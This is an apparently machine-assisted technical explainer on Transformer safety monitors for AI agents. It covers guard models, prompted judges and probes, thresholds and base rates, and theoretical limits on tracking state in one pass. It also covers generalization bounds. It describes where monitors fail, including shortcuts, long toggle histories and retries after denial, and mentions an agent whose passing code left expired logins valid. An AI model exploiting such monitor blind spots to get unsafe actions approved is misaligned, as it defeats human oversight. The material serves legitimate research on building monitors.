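# Transformers as safety monitors: how reliably they classify and veto unsafe actions

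## How does a Transformer come to veto an action?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. A user gives it a goal, and it runs commands, edits files, moves data or sends messages until the task is done. A safety monitor is a model that judges whether another system's input, output or proposed action is unsafe. The monitor has a veto if it judges the action before it runs and can stop it.

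A person can hold the veto. In its manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and after enough of them people stop looking closely at what they approve. Having a second model decide instead removes this fatigue but introduces a different source of error. The second model is usually a Transformer, a neural network whose layers use attention to pass information between the tokens in a sequence, and its verdict depends on how two numbers compare.

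### From text to a score

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the steps that follow in under fifty lines of pseudocode. Each token's number selects a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. The network adds a second vector for the token's position, because it would otherwise ignore the order of the words.

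Attention then moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all by multiplication with learned matrices. Multiplying the query at one position with the key at position $t$ gives a number for how much position $t$ matters there, and a normalization turns these numbers into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

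Here $d$ is the length of the query vector. The output is the average of the values, weighted by $\alpha_t$. In a monitor, this lets the position after a proposed command pick up information from a sentence the user wrote thousands of tokens earlier. Several of these mechanisms, called heads, run in parallel, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The attention heads and the feed-forward network together make up a layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the architecture, stacked such layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, has 96 layers, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

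In GPT-style models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position can draw on the whole input, so the model computes its verdict from that position's vector. A final matrix turns this vector into one raw number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *SEALGuard* (2025), which screens prompts in Southeast Asian languages, produces 152,064 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives each token's probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to give high probability to the tokens that came next in the training text.

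A monitor needs only two of the logits, the one for "unsafe" ($z_u$) and the one for "safe" ($z_s$). *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) discards every other token and applies the softmax to these two. The paper uses models that take images as well as text, but the method is general.

$$s = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}$$

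Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a code change, and the agent proposes a force-push, a command that overwrites the history of a code branch and can erase colleagues' work. The monitor's logits are 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.6 for "safe". Their exponentials are 3.32 and 13.46, so the score is 3.32 / (3.32 + 13.46), or about 0.20. The force-push runs if the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, but the monitor blocks it if the threshold is 0.1.

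The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, here −1.4. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor blocks an action unless the "unsafe" logit is more than about 2.2 below the "safe" logit. Systems without an explicit threshold still have one in effect. *SEALGuard* picks the most probable token, which with two labels amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of unsafe actions, so that a fifth of all actions scored 0.20 are in fact unsafe, but the arithmetic does not ensure this.

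### Guard models, prompted judges and probes

A guard model is a Transformer fine-tuned (trained further) to classify content or behaviour as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built one from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. Its input contains numbered policy categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the agent's. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, so an operator can take a score from the first token's probability. If the output begins with "unsafe", a list of the violated categories follows.

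A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with a written policy in its prompt. It needs no fine-tuning, so developers can change the policy by editing the prompt instead of building a new dataset. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its interface, includes a prompted judge that receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the candidate action, and returns "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for its Codex agent are prompted judges in commercial use.

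A probe uses a Transformer's internal activations instead of its text output. In *AGENT SAFETY FROM WITHIN*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) run the record of an agent's task through a Transformer whose weights stay fixed. They take a vector $x$ from one of its layers and compute $\sigma(u\cdot x + c)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits only $u$ and $c$, about a millionth as many parameters as full fine-tuning would change.

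A guard model's score, like a probe's, is based on a linear readout of the network's activations. The two-label softmax equals $\sigma(z_u - z_s)$, where $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", and each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final vector. The guard model's readout is fixed to the last layer and to the direction that separates the token "unsafe" from the token "safe". With a probe, the designers can choose the layer and fit the direction to labelled examples.

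Guard models and prompted judges can also generate written reasoning before the verdict. Anthropic's auto mode combines both approaches. Its first stage emits a single token, yes or no. A second stage processes the same input with an instruction to reason before deciding, but only if the first stage flags the action. Reasoning gives the model more computation before the verdict, since every generated token returns as input for another pass through all the layers, but it takes more time and money. It also changes what a score means, because the probability of the final "unsafe" now depends on the argument the model produced on that run. Some judges give no score. The one in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) returns "Allow" or "Block", and the system treats an invalid or late reply as a block.

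### Who decides what "unsafe" means

A guard model or a probe learns from labelled examples. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public dataset about harmlessness, generated replies with an internal model, and had Meta's red team (staff who test systems for harmful behaviour) label both. They used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for fine-tuning and the rest for evaluation.

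Labellers do not always agree. For *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM's family of guard models, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues had three people label each sample independently. Their agreement measured 0.88 for unethical behaviour in model responses but only 0.67 for responses in the category on manipulating AI systems. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with a third label, "controversial", for content between safe and unsafe. A monitor with a near-perfect score on such data has learned to match the majority opinion of one group of labellers, which is useful but can still be wrong.

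Real unsafe executions by agents are rare, so *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic examples. A language model plans a scenario with exactly one first unsafe action, and a simulator plays it out. The pipeline then keeps every step before that action and regenerates the rest twice, once with the agent declining and once with it reaching the goal safely. A separate harmless task uses the same tools, so the guard model can't succeed by treating a tool's name as a sign of danger. The labels come from how the examples are constructed, and automated checks discard badly formed cases. This method scales well, but the accidents come from a language model's plans and may not resemble those that happen in practice.

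Even a carefully assigned label is correct only relative to a policy. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to account for this. For some unsafe examples, they kept the example's text unchanged, deleted the categories it violated from the policy, and changed the label to "safe".

Whether an action is safe also depends on what the user authorized. Jiao and Anderson give the example of an agent asked to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the action is still unsafe because the user wanted a review, not a payment. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not cover a batch deletion. Where authorization is unclear, forcing the classifier to either allow or block may be the wrong design. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds a third verdict, asking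 the human, for cases such as a missing safety-critical detail or an irreversible effect. This is called deferral.

### Two kinds of error and the base rate

Once there is a ground truth, a verdict has four possible outcomes.

| | The action is unsafe | The action is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocks | True positive | False positive |
| Monitor allows | False negative | True negative |

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe actions that the monitor allows, and recall is one minus this rate. The false positive rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks. When the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1, false negatives fall or stay the same, and false positives rise or stay the same.

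The share of a monitor's blocks that are correct depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all judged actions that are unsafe. Suppose a monitor with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% judges 10,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe (a base rate of 0.2%). It blocks 18 unsafe actions and misses 2, but it also blocks about 100 safe ones, so only about 15% of its blocks are correct. If 2,000 of the 10,000 actions were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, 96% of its blocks would be correct.

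Test sets tend to resemble the second situation. For instance, *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark with 120 unsafe and 120 safe cases. The base rate in real traffic is hard to establish, because that requires finding the unsafe actions, which is the problem the monitor is meant to solve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer and 7 were denied. The resulting denial rate can differ from the base rate, because it includes any safe actions that the reviewer blocked and leaves out any unsafe ones that it let through.

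### Why an action is harder to judge than a sentence

A threat or slur is often recognizable from its words alone, but whether a command to delete a folder is harmless or disastrous depends on who made the folder and what the user asked for. Zheng and colleagues therefore give their guard model the user's request, the specifications of the available tools, all earlier actions with their results, and the candidate action. The ordered record of user messages, tool calls and tool results is called a trajectory, and designers differ on how much of it to give the monitor. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* receives up to 20 earlier steps, while Anthropic's classifier receives user messages and tool calls but no tool results.

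Actions also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A false negative rate gives every missed action the same weight, regardless of its harm score.

A blocked agent may get to try again. In *OSGuard*, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes a revised action from the same state, which the monitor judges afresh. Anthropic's system also lets the agent continue, but stops it after three denials in a row or twenty in total. Per-action error rates therefore understate the risk over a whole task. If each attempt at an unsafe step had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three attempts passed would be about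 27%. Real attempts are hardly independent, since a monitor may block a near-copy of a command for the same reason it blocked the original. The agent may also switch to a safe route, as Trębacz and colleagues report it did after more than half of denials in Codex.

Some failures involve no single action that a monitor could veto. Feng and colleagues describe a coding agent that added a "remember me" login to a backup program and finished with its tests passing. Each step it took was permissible, but it never added the check that rejects expired sessions, so old login cookies kept working.

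### From game-playing blockers to agent monitors

Learned vetoes predate language-model agents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, to master Atari games without ever making certain errors they had defined as catastrophic. A human watched the agent for about four and a half hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The researchers then trained a "Blocker" to imitate these interventions. The Blocker was a convolutional network, a type suited to images, rather than a Transformer, but it worked on the same principle as later monitors. It computed a score between 0 and 1 and blocked any action that scored above a threshold, which the researchers set low to avoid missing catastrophic actions.

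The Blocker prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, where they were simple to recognize. In Road Runner, where they were more varied, deaths per frame fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001, but not to zero. Saunders and colleagues noted that the agent reaches new situations as it learns, so the Blocker has to judge cases unlike those it trained on, a problem that ordinary classifiers face to a lesser degree. A later paper on the same idea, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), reported 100% recall on held-out data for one type of blocker at three of four training-set sizes. That is encouraging, but held-out data from the same source don't test how a blocker handles new situations.

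In 2023, Llama Guard applied the learned veto to conversation. Moderation services at the time enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish a user's request from a model's reply. Llama Guard takes the policy as part of its input, so the policy can be changed, and it classifies requests and replies separately. Later guard models monitored agents. Zheng and colleagues describe a progression from Safiron (2025), which assesses an agent's complete plan before execution, to TS-Guard, which assesses individual tool calls. Monitors reached ordinary users in 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a classifier that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic warns that the classifier may err when the user's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI says that Codex Auto-review changes the reviewer without granting new permissions.

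The Road Runner result has several possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. Perhaps no setting of the Blocker's weights could express the overseer's rule. Perhaps a good setting existed, but training on a few hours of examples failed to find it. Or perhaps training found a rule that fitted the recorded frames but failed on later ones. A Transformer that monitors force-pushes could fail in the same ways. There may be no setting of its weights that computes "block this unless the user authorized overwriting this branch", which would be a problem of expressivity. If such a setting exists, training on finite data may still miss it and find a shortcut, such as blocking every command that contains the word "force", which would be a problem of learnability. A rule that training did find may still fail under distribution shift, when the monitor encounters tools and tasks absent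 from the training data. Successful training would show that the network can express the rule, since training can only find a setting that exists, but expressivity doesn't guarantee that training will find the rule.

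## What can a Transformer compute before it gives a verdict?

The negative results of expressivity theory matter most for a safety monitor, because more training data won't fix a monitor if no setting of its weights can carry out a check that the policy depends on.

Suppose the branch in the force-push example has a protection that makes the server reject force-pushes, and the agent has switched this protection on and off during its task. A force-push is harmless while the protection is on and destructive while it is off, so the monitor has to work out from the trajectory whether the protection is currently on. The protection starts on, and some of the trajectory's $n$ entries switch it.

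The difficulty depends on how the record describes a switch. If each such entry states the new value, for instance "protection off", the monitor only needs to find the latest one. If the record shows only "toggle", no single entry contains the answer. Let $x_i$ be 1 if entry $i$ is a toggle and 0 otherwise. The protection is off exactly when

$$(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n) \bmod 2 = 1.$$

This is the parity function. It depends on every entry, since one toggle more or less, anywhere in the record, reverses the answer.

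### A fixed number of layers

A person could keep track of the state by reading the $n$ entries in order, which takes $n$ steps, each building on the one before. In a single forward pass through a Transformer, the sequential steps are the layers, each of which uses the results of the layer below. A longer trajectory adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but it adds no layers.

Boolean circuits are structured like Transformers. A circuit connects simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, from the inputs to an output, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that link Transformers to circuits. The standard proof replaces the operations in each layer with small circuits and joins them, so a network with a constant number of layers becomes a circuit of constant depth.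 The survey defines a network as accepting an input when its output probability is at least 1/2, the same rule a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 uses to block an action.

These theorems concern a single network that has to be right for every input length $n$. For any one length, a large enough network could store all the answers in a table. An impossibility theorem therefore means that the network fails once the input is long enough, but the theorem usually doesn't give that length.

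### Circuits with and without counting

The results depend on how a proof models attention. In a real Transformer, the softmax spreads weight over many positions. Many proofs replace it with hard attention, in which each head selects exactly one position, because this makes the network easier to analyse with logic.

The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that hard-attention Transformers without position vectors recognize exactly the star-free languages if each position can use only earlier ones. Star-free languages are sets of strings definable by the order of events, without counting in cycles such as odd and even. "The latest protection entry is 'off'" is a star-free condition because it means that some entry sets the protection to off and no later entry sets it to on. Parity is not star-free because it requires counting in cycles. The result is both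 an upper bound (no such network recognizes any other language) and a lower bound (some such network recognizes each star-free language).

*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) proves that if positions can also use later ones, hard attention can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. AC⁰ excludes parity and majority, which is whether at least half of $n$ entries are 1. A monitor would have to compute majority if a policy allowed a software release once half of the automated checks had passed. The proof for parity under hard attention fixes some of the entries so that the heads select only from those. The output then does not depend on the remaining entries, although flipping one of them would change the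 correct answer. AC⁰ is only an upper bound, so these networks may still be unable to solve a problem inside it.

This argument doesn't apply to softmax attention, because softmax attention can average. A head that gives equal weight to all entries outputs the share of them that are toggles. To match this, a circuit needs majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding these gates to AC⁰ gives the class TC⁰, and softmax Transformers stay within it if their numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits. With a fixed number of bits, a head can't spread its attention evenly over arbitrarily long inputs, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the networks are then limited to AC⁰.

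Parity lies inside TC⁰. A majority gate with some constant inputs can compute $T_k$, which is 1 if at least $k$ entries are toggles and 0 otherwise. The protection is off exactly when $T_k = 1$ and $T_{k+1} = 0$ for some odd $k$. With three toggles, for example, $T_3 = 1$ and $T_4 = 0$, so the protection is off. The circuit gets wider as $n$ grows, but its depth stays constant. Since TC⁰ is an upper bound on what a Transformer can compute, this shows only that the theory doesn't rule parity out.

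The count is enough for a toggle because order doesn't matter. But if five accounts hold five roles and the agent swaps roles between accounts many times, the monitor has to follow the swaps in sequence to know which account is now the administrator. *M²RNN* (2026) contrasts parity, a simple case of this "state tracking", with the problem of composing rearrangements of five objects, which is complete for a class called NC¹. A constant-depth circuit for a complete problem would yield one for every problem in the class. Most theorists conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, in which case no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the roles through arbitrarily long trajectories in a single pass. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) suggests that variants of this problem could arise within ordinary text prediction. Nobody has proved the conjecture, or even that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems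 solvable in polynomial time.

### Counting and communication

Upper bounds can't establish that a Transformer succeeds at anything. C-RASP, a small programming language, approaches the question from the other side. Every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax Transformer, so each program proves a lower bound. A program can move information between positions only by counting the earlier entries that have some property $B$:

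$$C(i) = \#[\,j \le i : B(j)\,]$$

A C-RASP program can compute majority with two counts and a comparison, but no C-RASP program can compute parity. The language also lacks content-dependent attention, in which a query about "protection" picks out the entries about protection.

Massively Parallel Computation (MPC) treats the positions as machines that exchange messages. Each machine holds a small part of the input, and in each round it does any amount of local work and sends a limited amount of data. A problem is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough. For parity, each machine can send whether it holds an odd or even number of toggles, and other machines combine the results. MPC can simulate a Transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, so it gives an upper bound on what the Transformer can compute. Simulating MPC with a Transformer requires unlimited computation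 inside each layer and a width that grows with the input.

The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) cuts the trajectory at an arbitrary point and measures how much information the later part needs from the earlier part. It allows an $a$-bit summary and $b$ tokens selected by attention, and a problem is easy if constant values of $a$ and $b$ work for every length. One bit, "off so far", is enough for the toggles. For majority, the summary has to include a running count. If the cut falls in the middle of a list of 1,000 checks, the count can take 501 values, which requires nine bits. Longer lists require more, so majority is hard under BAPO. BAPO is a proposed model of the bandwidth limits in language models, and no theorem connects it to Transformers.

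| Theory | Model of attention | Formal link to Transformers | Toggles (parity) | Latest value (one-hop lookup) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard, earlier positions only | Exact, for hard attention | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| AC⁰ | Hard, both directions | Upper bound | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| TC⁰ | Softmax | Upper bound | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| C-RASP | Equal weights, used for counting | Lower bound | Hard | Hard | Easy |
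| MPC | Message passing | Upper bound; lower bound only for unrealistic networks | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| BAPO | Short summary plus selected tokens | None | Easy | Easy | Hard |

### Testing the theories against trained networks

The theories disagree in each of the last three columns, so experiments can tell them apart. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares these six theories and a seventh, Sensitivity, which concerns what training can find. It derives each theory's predictions for 19 tasks and proves new results where the literature had gaps. The tasks include Boolean functions of the whole input, lookups by position, functions of a few hidden positions, binary addition, bracket matching and questions about paths in graphs.

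Another family, k-hop induction, generalizes the latest-value lookup. One hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it. If a record ends with the word "protection", one hop leads to "on" or "off". If it leads instead to the name of another setting, such as "staging", a second hop has to look up its value.

The researchers ran three kinds of experiment:

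- They trained four-layer Transformers from scratch on each task, at input lengths from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples and five random seeds.
- They trained other small Transformers on short inputs and tested them on longer ones.
- They gave the tasks, described in plain language, to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. The models included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and inputs were up to 128 items long.

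Success required a normalized accuracy of 90%. Normalized accuracy is $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which allows comparison between tasks with different chance levels. For parity, $b$ is 0.5, so a network had to get 95% of the answers right. The grading was generous, since one successful seed was enough for the small networks and one successful model was enough for the pretrained ones.

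No theory matched all the results. In the first experiment, C-RASP came closest with 16 correct predictions out of 19, followed by star-free languages with 15, while TC⁰ and MPC each got 10. Across the seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions matched the first experiment, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones did. An "easy" prediction is often based on a hand-built construction that training may never find, or only on an upper bound that doesn't rule the task out.

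Always predicting "hard" is a useful baseline for these scores, because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. It would have been right on 11 of the 19 tasks in the first experiment. For the pretrained models, it would have been right on 15 of 17, while the best theory was right on 12. C-RASP and star-free languages may lead partly because they predict failure so often.

Parity shows how a correct prediction can rest on the wrong explanation. The small Transformers failed to learn it, as theory based on star-free languages, AC⁰ and C-RASP predicts. But the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right, even though there are only 256 eight-bit strings and they trained on 65,536 examples of that length. Constructions with averaging attention can compute parity in theory, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to training. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and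 colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Its four-layer networks learned to add 128 numbers modulo 60 in a single pass, and the answer also determines whether the total is odd. They were trained on the correct running total at every position instead of only the final answer, which may explain why they succeeded.

The small networks also learned some tasks that theories predict they would fail. They learned majority, which is hard under the theories based on star-free languages, AC⁰ and BAPO, and one-hop lookup, which is hard under C-RASP. The wrong predictions match what each theory leaves out, since hard attention can't average over the input and C-RASP can't select entries by content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for a lookup among $2^m$ stored items, one softmax head needs a width that grows in proportion to $m$, while a C-RASP program has to grow at least in proportion to $2^m/m$.

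The networks' success at lookup barely extended to multiple hops. They solved two hops only at length 8 and never solved three, although a known construction can solve either with just three layers. A guard model that reliably finds "protection off" may therefore still fail when the entry refers to another setting.

By contrast, when the pretrained models answered without reasoning, they failed at majority and one-hop lookup at length 128 and reliably solved only tasks that require spotting a single item, such as whether a list contains a given connection. Strings of random letters are unlike real agent logs, and newer models may do better. A guard model, pretrained and then fine-tuned, also differs from both kinds of network in the study. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a prompted judge can count or look things up in one pass just because the architecture allows it.

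### What written reasoning adds

Reasoning before the verdict lets a Transformer compute more steps in sequence than its fixed number of layers allows in one pass, because each generated token brings another pass. In the toggle example, the monitor can go through the entries and write the state after each one (on, off, off, on). A single pass can compute each new state, since it depends only on the previous state and one entry. The verdict then requires only the last state.

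What a Transformer can compute depends on how many reasoning tokens it generates first. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that reasoning tokens proportional in number to $\log n$ extend what it can do only slightly. With a number proportional to $n$, and mild assumptions about the architecture, it can recognize every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, and they include both the toggles and the role swaps. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. Schnabel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for BAPO, that constant bandwidth per token is enough for any problem a computer can decide, including majority, given enough reasoning tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) starts from this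 result.

He and colleagues tested the effect on a problem like the role swaps, in which a network must combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and name the result out of 60 possibilities. Networks that wrote down every intermediate result were right at all sequence lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Without written steps, two-layer networks could follow about 8 rearrangements, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. Writing down only some of the intermediate results didn't help.

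For a monitor, this creates a difference between a single-token verdict and a reasoned one. He et al. prove that any constant number of passes has the same kind of limit as one pass, so neither a vote among five single-token judges nor reasoning capped at 50 tokens removes it. The reasoning has to grow with the length of the trajectory, and it has to come before the verdict, because an explanation generated after the word "unsafe" can't influence that word. In a two-stage monitor that reasons only about flagged actions, the first stage still has to flag an unsafe action in a single pass.

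If a model can solve the task in one pass, reasoning adds unnecessary computation. He et al. mention guardrails among the tasks that one pass should be able to handle. That is plausible for detecting a threat in a chat message, but less so for judging an action whose safety depends on a long history.

More computational power doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Even with its full reasoning, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was right on a verbal version of the rearrangement problem 62% of the time after four steps and 29% after eight. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, while five models solved at most one. GPT-5 did better on the tasks of Altabaa and colleagues, solving most of them up to length 128 with a medium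 amount of reasoning. The exceptions were binary addition and bracket matching, though the answer format probably contributed to the bracket-matching failures.

Designers can also get the benefit of written steps without having the monitor write them. If the agent's tools record the new state after each switch, the hard version of the protection problem becomes the easy one. Ordinary software could also track the state and add it to the monitor's input. A toggle counter takes a few lines of code and makes no errors on long records.

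### From theorems to "unsafe"

The theorems bound sub-tasks that a policy may contain, such as tracking a state or counting approvals. They can't place "unsafe" itself inside or outside TC⁰, because it has no formal definition. Suppose that in some set of trajectories a force-push is unsafe exactly when the protection is off. A monitor that judged all of them correctly would also have determined whether the protection was on, so a limit on tracking that state is a limit on the monitor. But a monitor could handle every toggle, count and lookup correctly and still misjudge what the user authorized.

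A worst-case limit also doesn't determine how often a monitor errs. He and colleagues point out that a single pass can get nearly all inputs right on a problem that no single pass can solve in general. Few agents will switch a protection on and off hundreds of times, so a monitor that fails only on such trajectories could have a very low false negative rate. Commercial language models also have far more layers than the networks that tracked 110 rearrangements, but those networks were trained only on that problem, while a monitor is trained on many kinds of danger.

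A policy can sometimes avoid the hard sub-task. The monitor could block every force-push, or defer it to a person, if the trajectory contains any toggle. It then only has to detect whether a toggle occurs instead of computing parity. All seven theories predict that this is easy, and the small Transformers learned it. However, the policy produces a false positive whenever an even number of toggles has left the protection on.

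## What does learning theory guarantee about a trained Transformer?

Even if some setting of a Transformer's weights gives the right verdicts, it helps only if training finds it. Developers know how often a trained monitor errs on its training examples, but they need to know its true error, which is the expected error rate on new examples from the same source. Learning theorists try to bound the true error using the error rate on the training examples.

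### Counting the possible models

If developers choose a single model before looking at a sample of $n$ labelled actions, each drawn independently from the same source, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the model's true error exceeds its error on the sample by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$.

Training works differently. It searches a set $H$ of possible models for one that fits these particular examples, so the winner may owe its low error to luck. The chance that the sample is this misleading about at least one model in the set is at most the sum of the individual chances, $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this sum equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the classical bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

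$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A guard model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so $|H|$ is 2 to the power of 128 billion and $\ln|H|$ is about 89 billion. With a million labelled examples, the square root is about 210. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out no error rate, and researchers call it vacuous. Reducing the square root to 0.05 would take about 18 trillion labelled examples.

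A held-out test avoids this problem because developers finish the model before they use the test examples. The set then contains one model, so $\ln|H|$ is zero. With 10,000 independent examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.012. If a guard model misclassifies 3% of the test actions, its true error rate is at most about 4.2%, with 95% confidence. If the developers use the same test to pick the best of 100 versions, the margin grows from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

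This guarantee applies only to actions from the same source as the test examples. If the test actions came from agents with one set of tools, the guarantee doesn't limit the error on actions that use other tools. The test examples also have to be independent, and 10,000 actions from 50 trajectories are not, because actions in the same trajectory share a user, a task and often a mistake.

### Bounds for language models

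The classical bound uses the same term, $\ln|H|$, for every model, however simple. A refinement assigns each model $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before training and replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$. If models with short descriptions get a high probability, this term is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$, where $C$ is the model's compressed size in bits. A model therefore gets a useful guarantee if it fits the training data and compresses into a small file.

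Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this idea in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) to compute the first informative bounds for language models. They trained a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and counted each training document as one example. The bound guarantees that the model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The bound for the uncompressed model was 100%. Compression also reduced the quality of the model's text, which was often ungrammatical.

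*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) made the bounds much tighter by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the paper used a form of the bound that allows each item to depend on earlier ones. For LLaMA2 models with two bits per weight and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound on the error rate of the model's top guess was 47.5% with 7 billion weights and 58.26% with 70 billion.

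The improvement comes largely from the amount of data. A model with 7 billion weights at two bits each takes up 14 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term is about 0.06, but with a million labelled verdicts it would be about 70. There are trillions of tokens of pretraining text, while the Llama Guard dataset had fewer than 14,000 labelled examples.

The token bound limits the average error if the next token after each context in the dataset were drawn again. It doesn't cover new contexts, and nearly every trajectory that a monitor reads is a new context. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average error is still informative because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They found that an approximation of it correlated closely with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. They also found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2, so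 further training for a particular use can weaken this kind of guarantee.

Larger models don't necessarily have worse bounds. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) considers models that grow in proportion to their training data. As these models grow, the number of weights per token stays constant, the loss varies less and the weights compress better, so the predicted gap between training loss and true loss shrinks. This result again concerns next-token prediction, not verdicts.

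### Bounds for classifiers

A prompted judge is an easier case, because its developers choose only a prompt. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) computed bounds for Gemini 2.0 Flash as a hate-speech classifier. They treated the possible prompts as the set $H$ and gave each one the probability that a language model assigns to its text, so a short, natural prompt adds little to the bound.

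The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. Its error bound was 46.8%, which was the best guarantee but still about four times the measured error. A much longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone by an automated search, had a lower training error of 8.7% but a higher test error of 14.1%, and its bound was a vacuous 163%. The comparison supports the idea that a complicated prompt can fit the training examples too closely, although the dataset was small.

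*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) has the closest result for probes. It computes bounds for a small classifier trained on the outputs of language models to separate hateful tweets from others. Because the language models are fixed, their weights don't count toward the bounds.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, can bound the error of any classifier without changing it or its training. They train a second, simpler model $h$ that has a good bound of its own. Whenever the original model $f$ makes an error, either $h$ makes the same error or the two models disagree, so

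$$\text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(h) + P(f \ne h).$$

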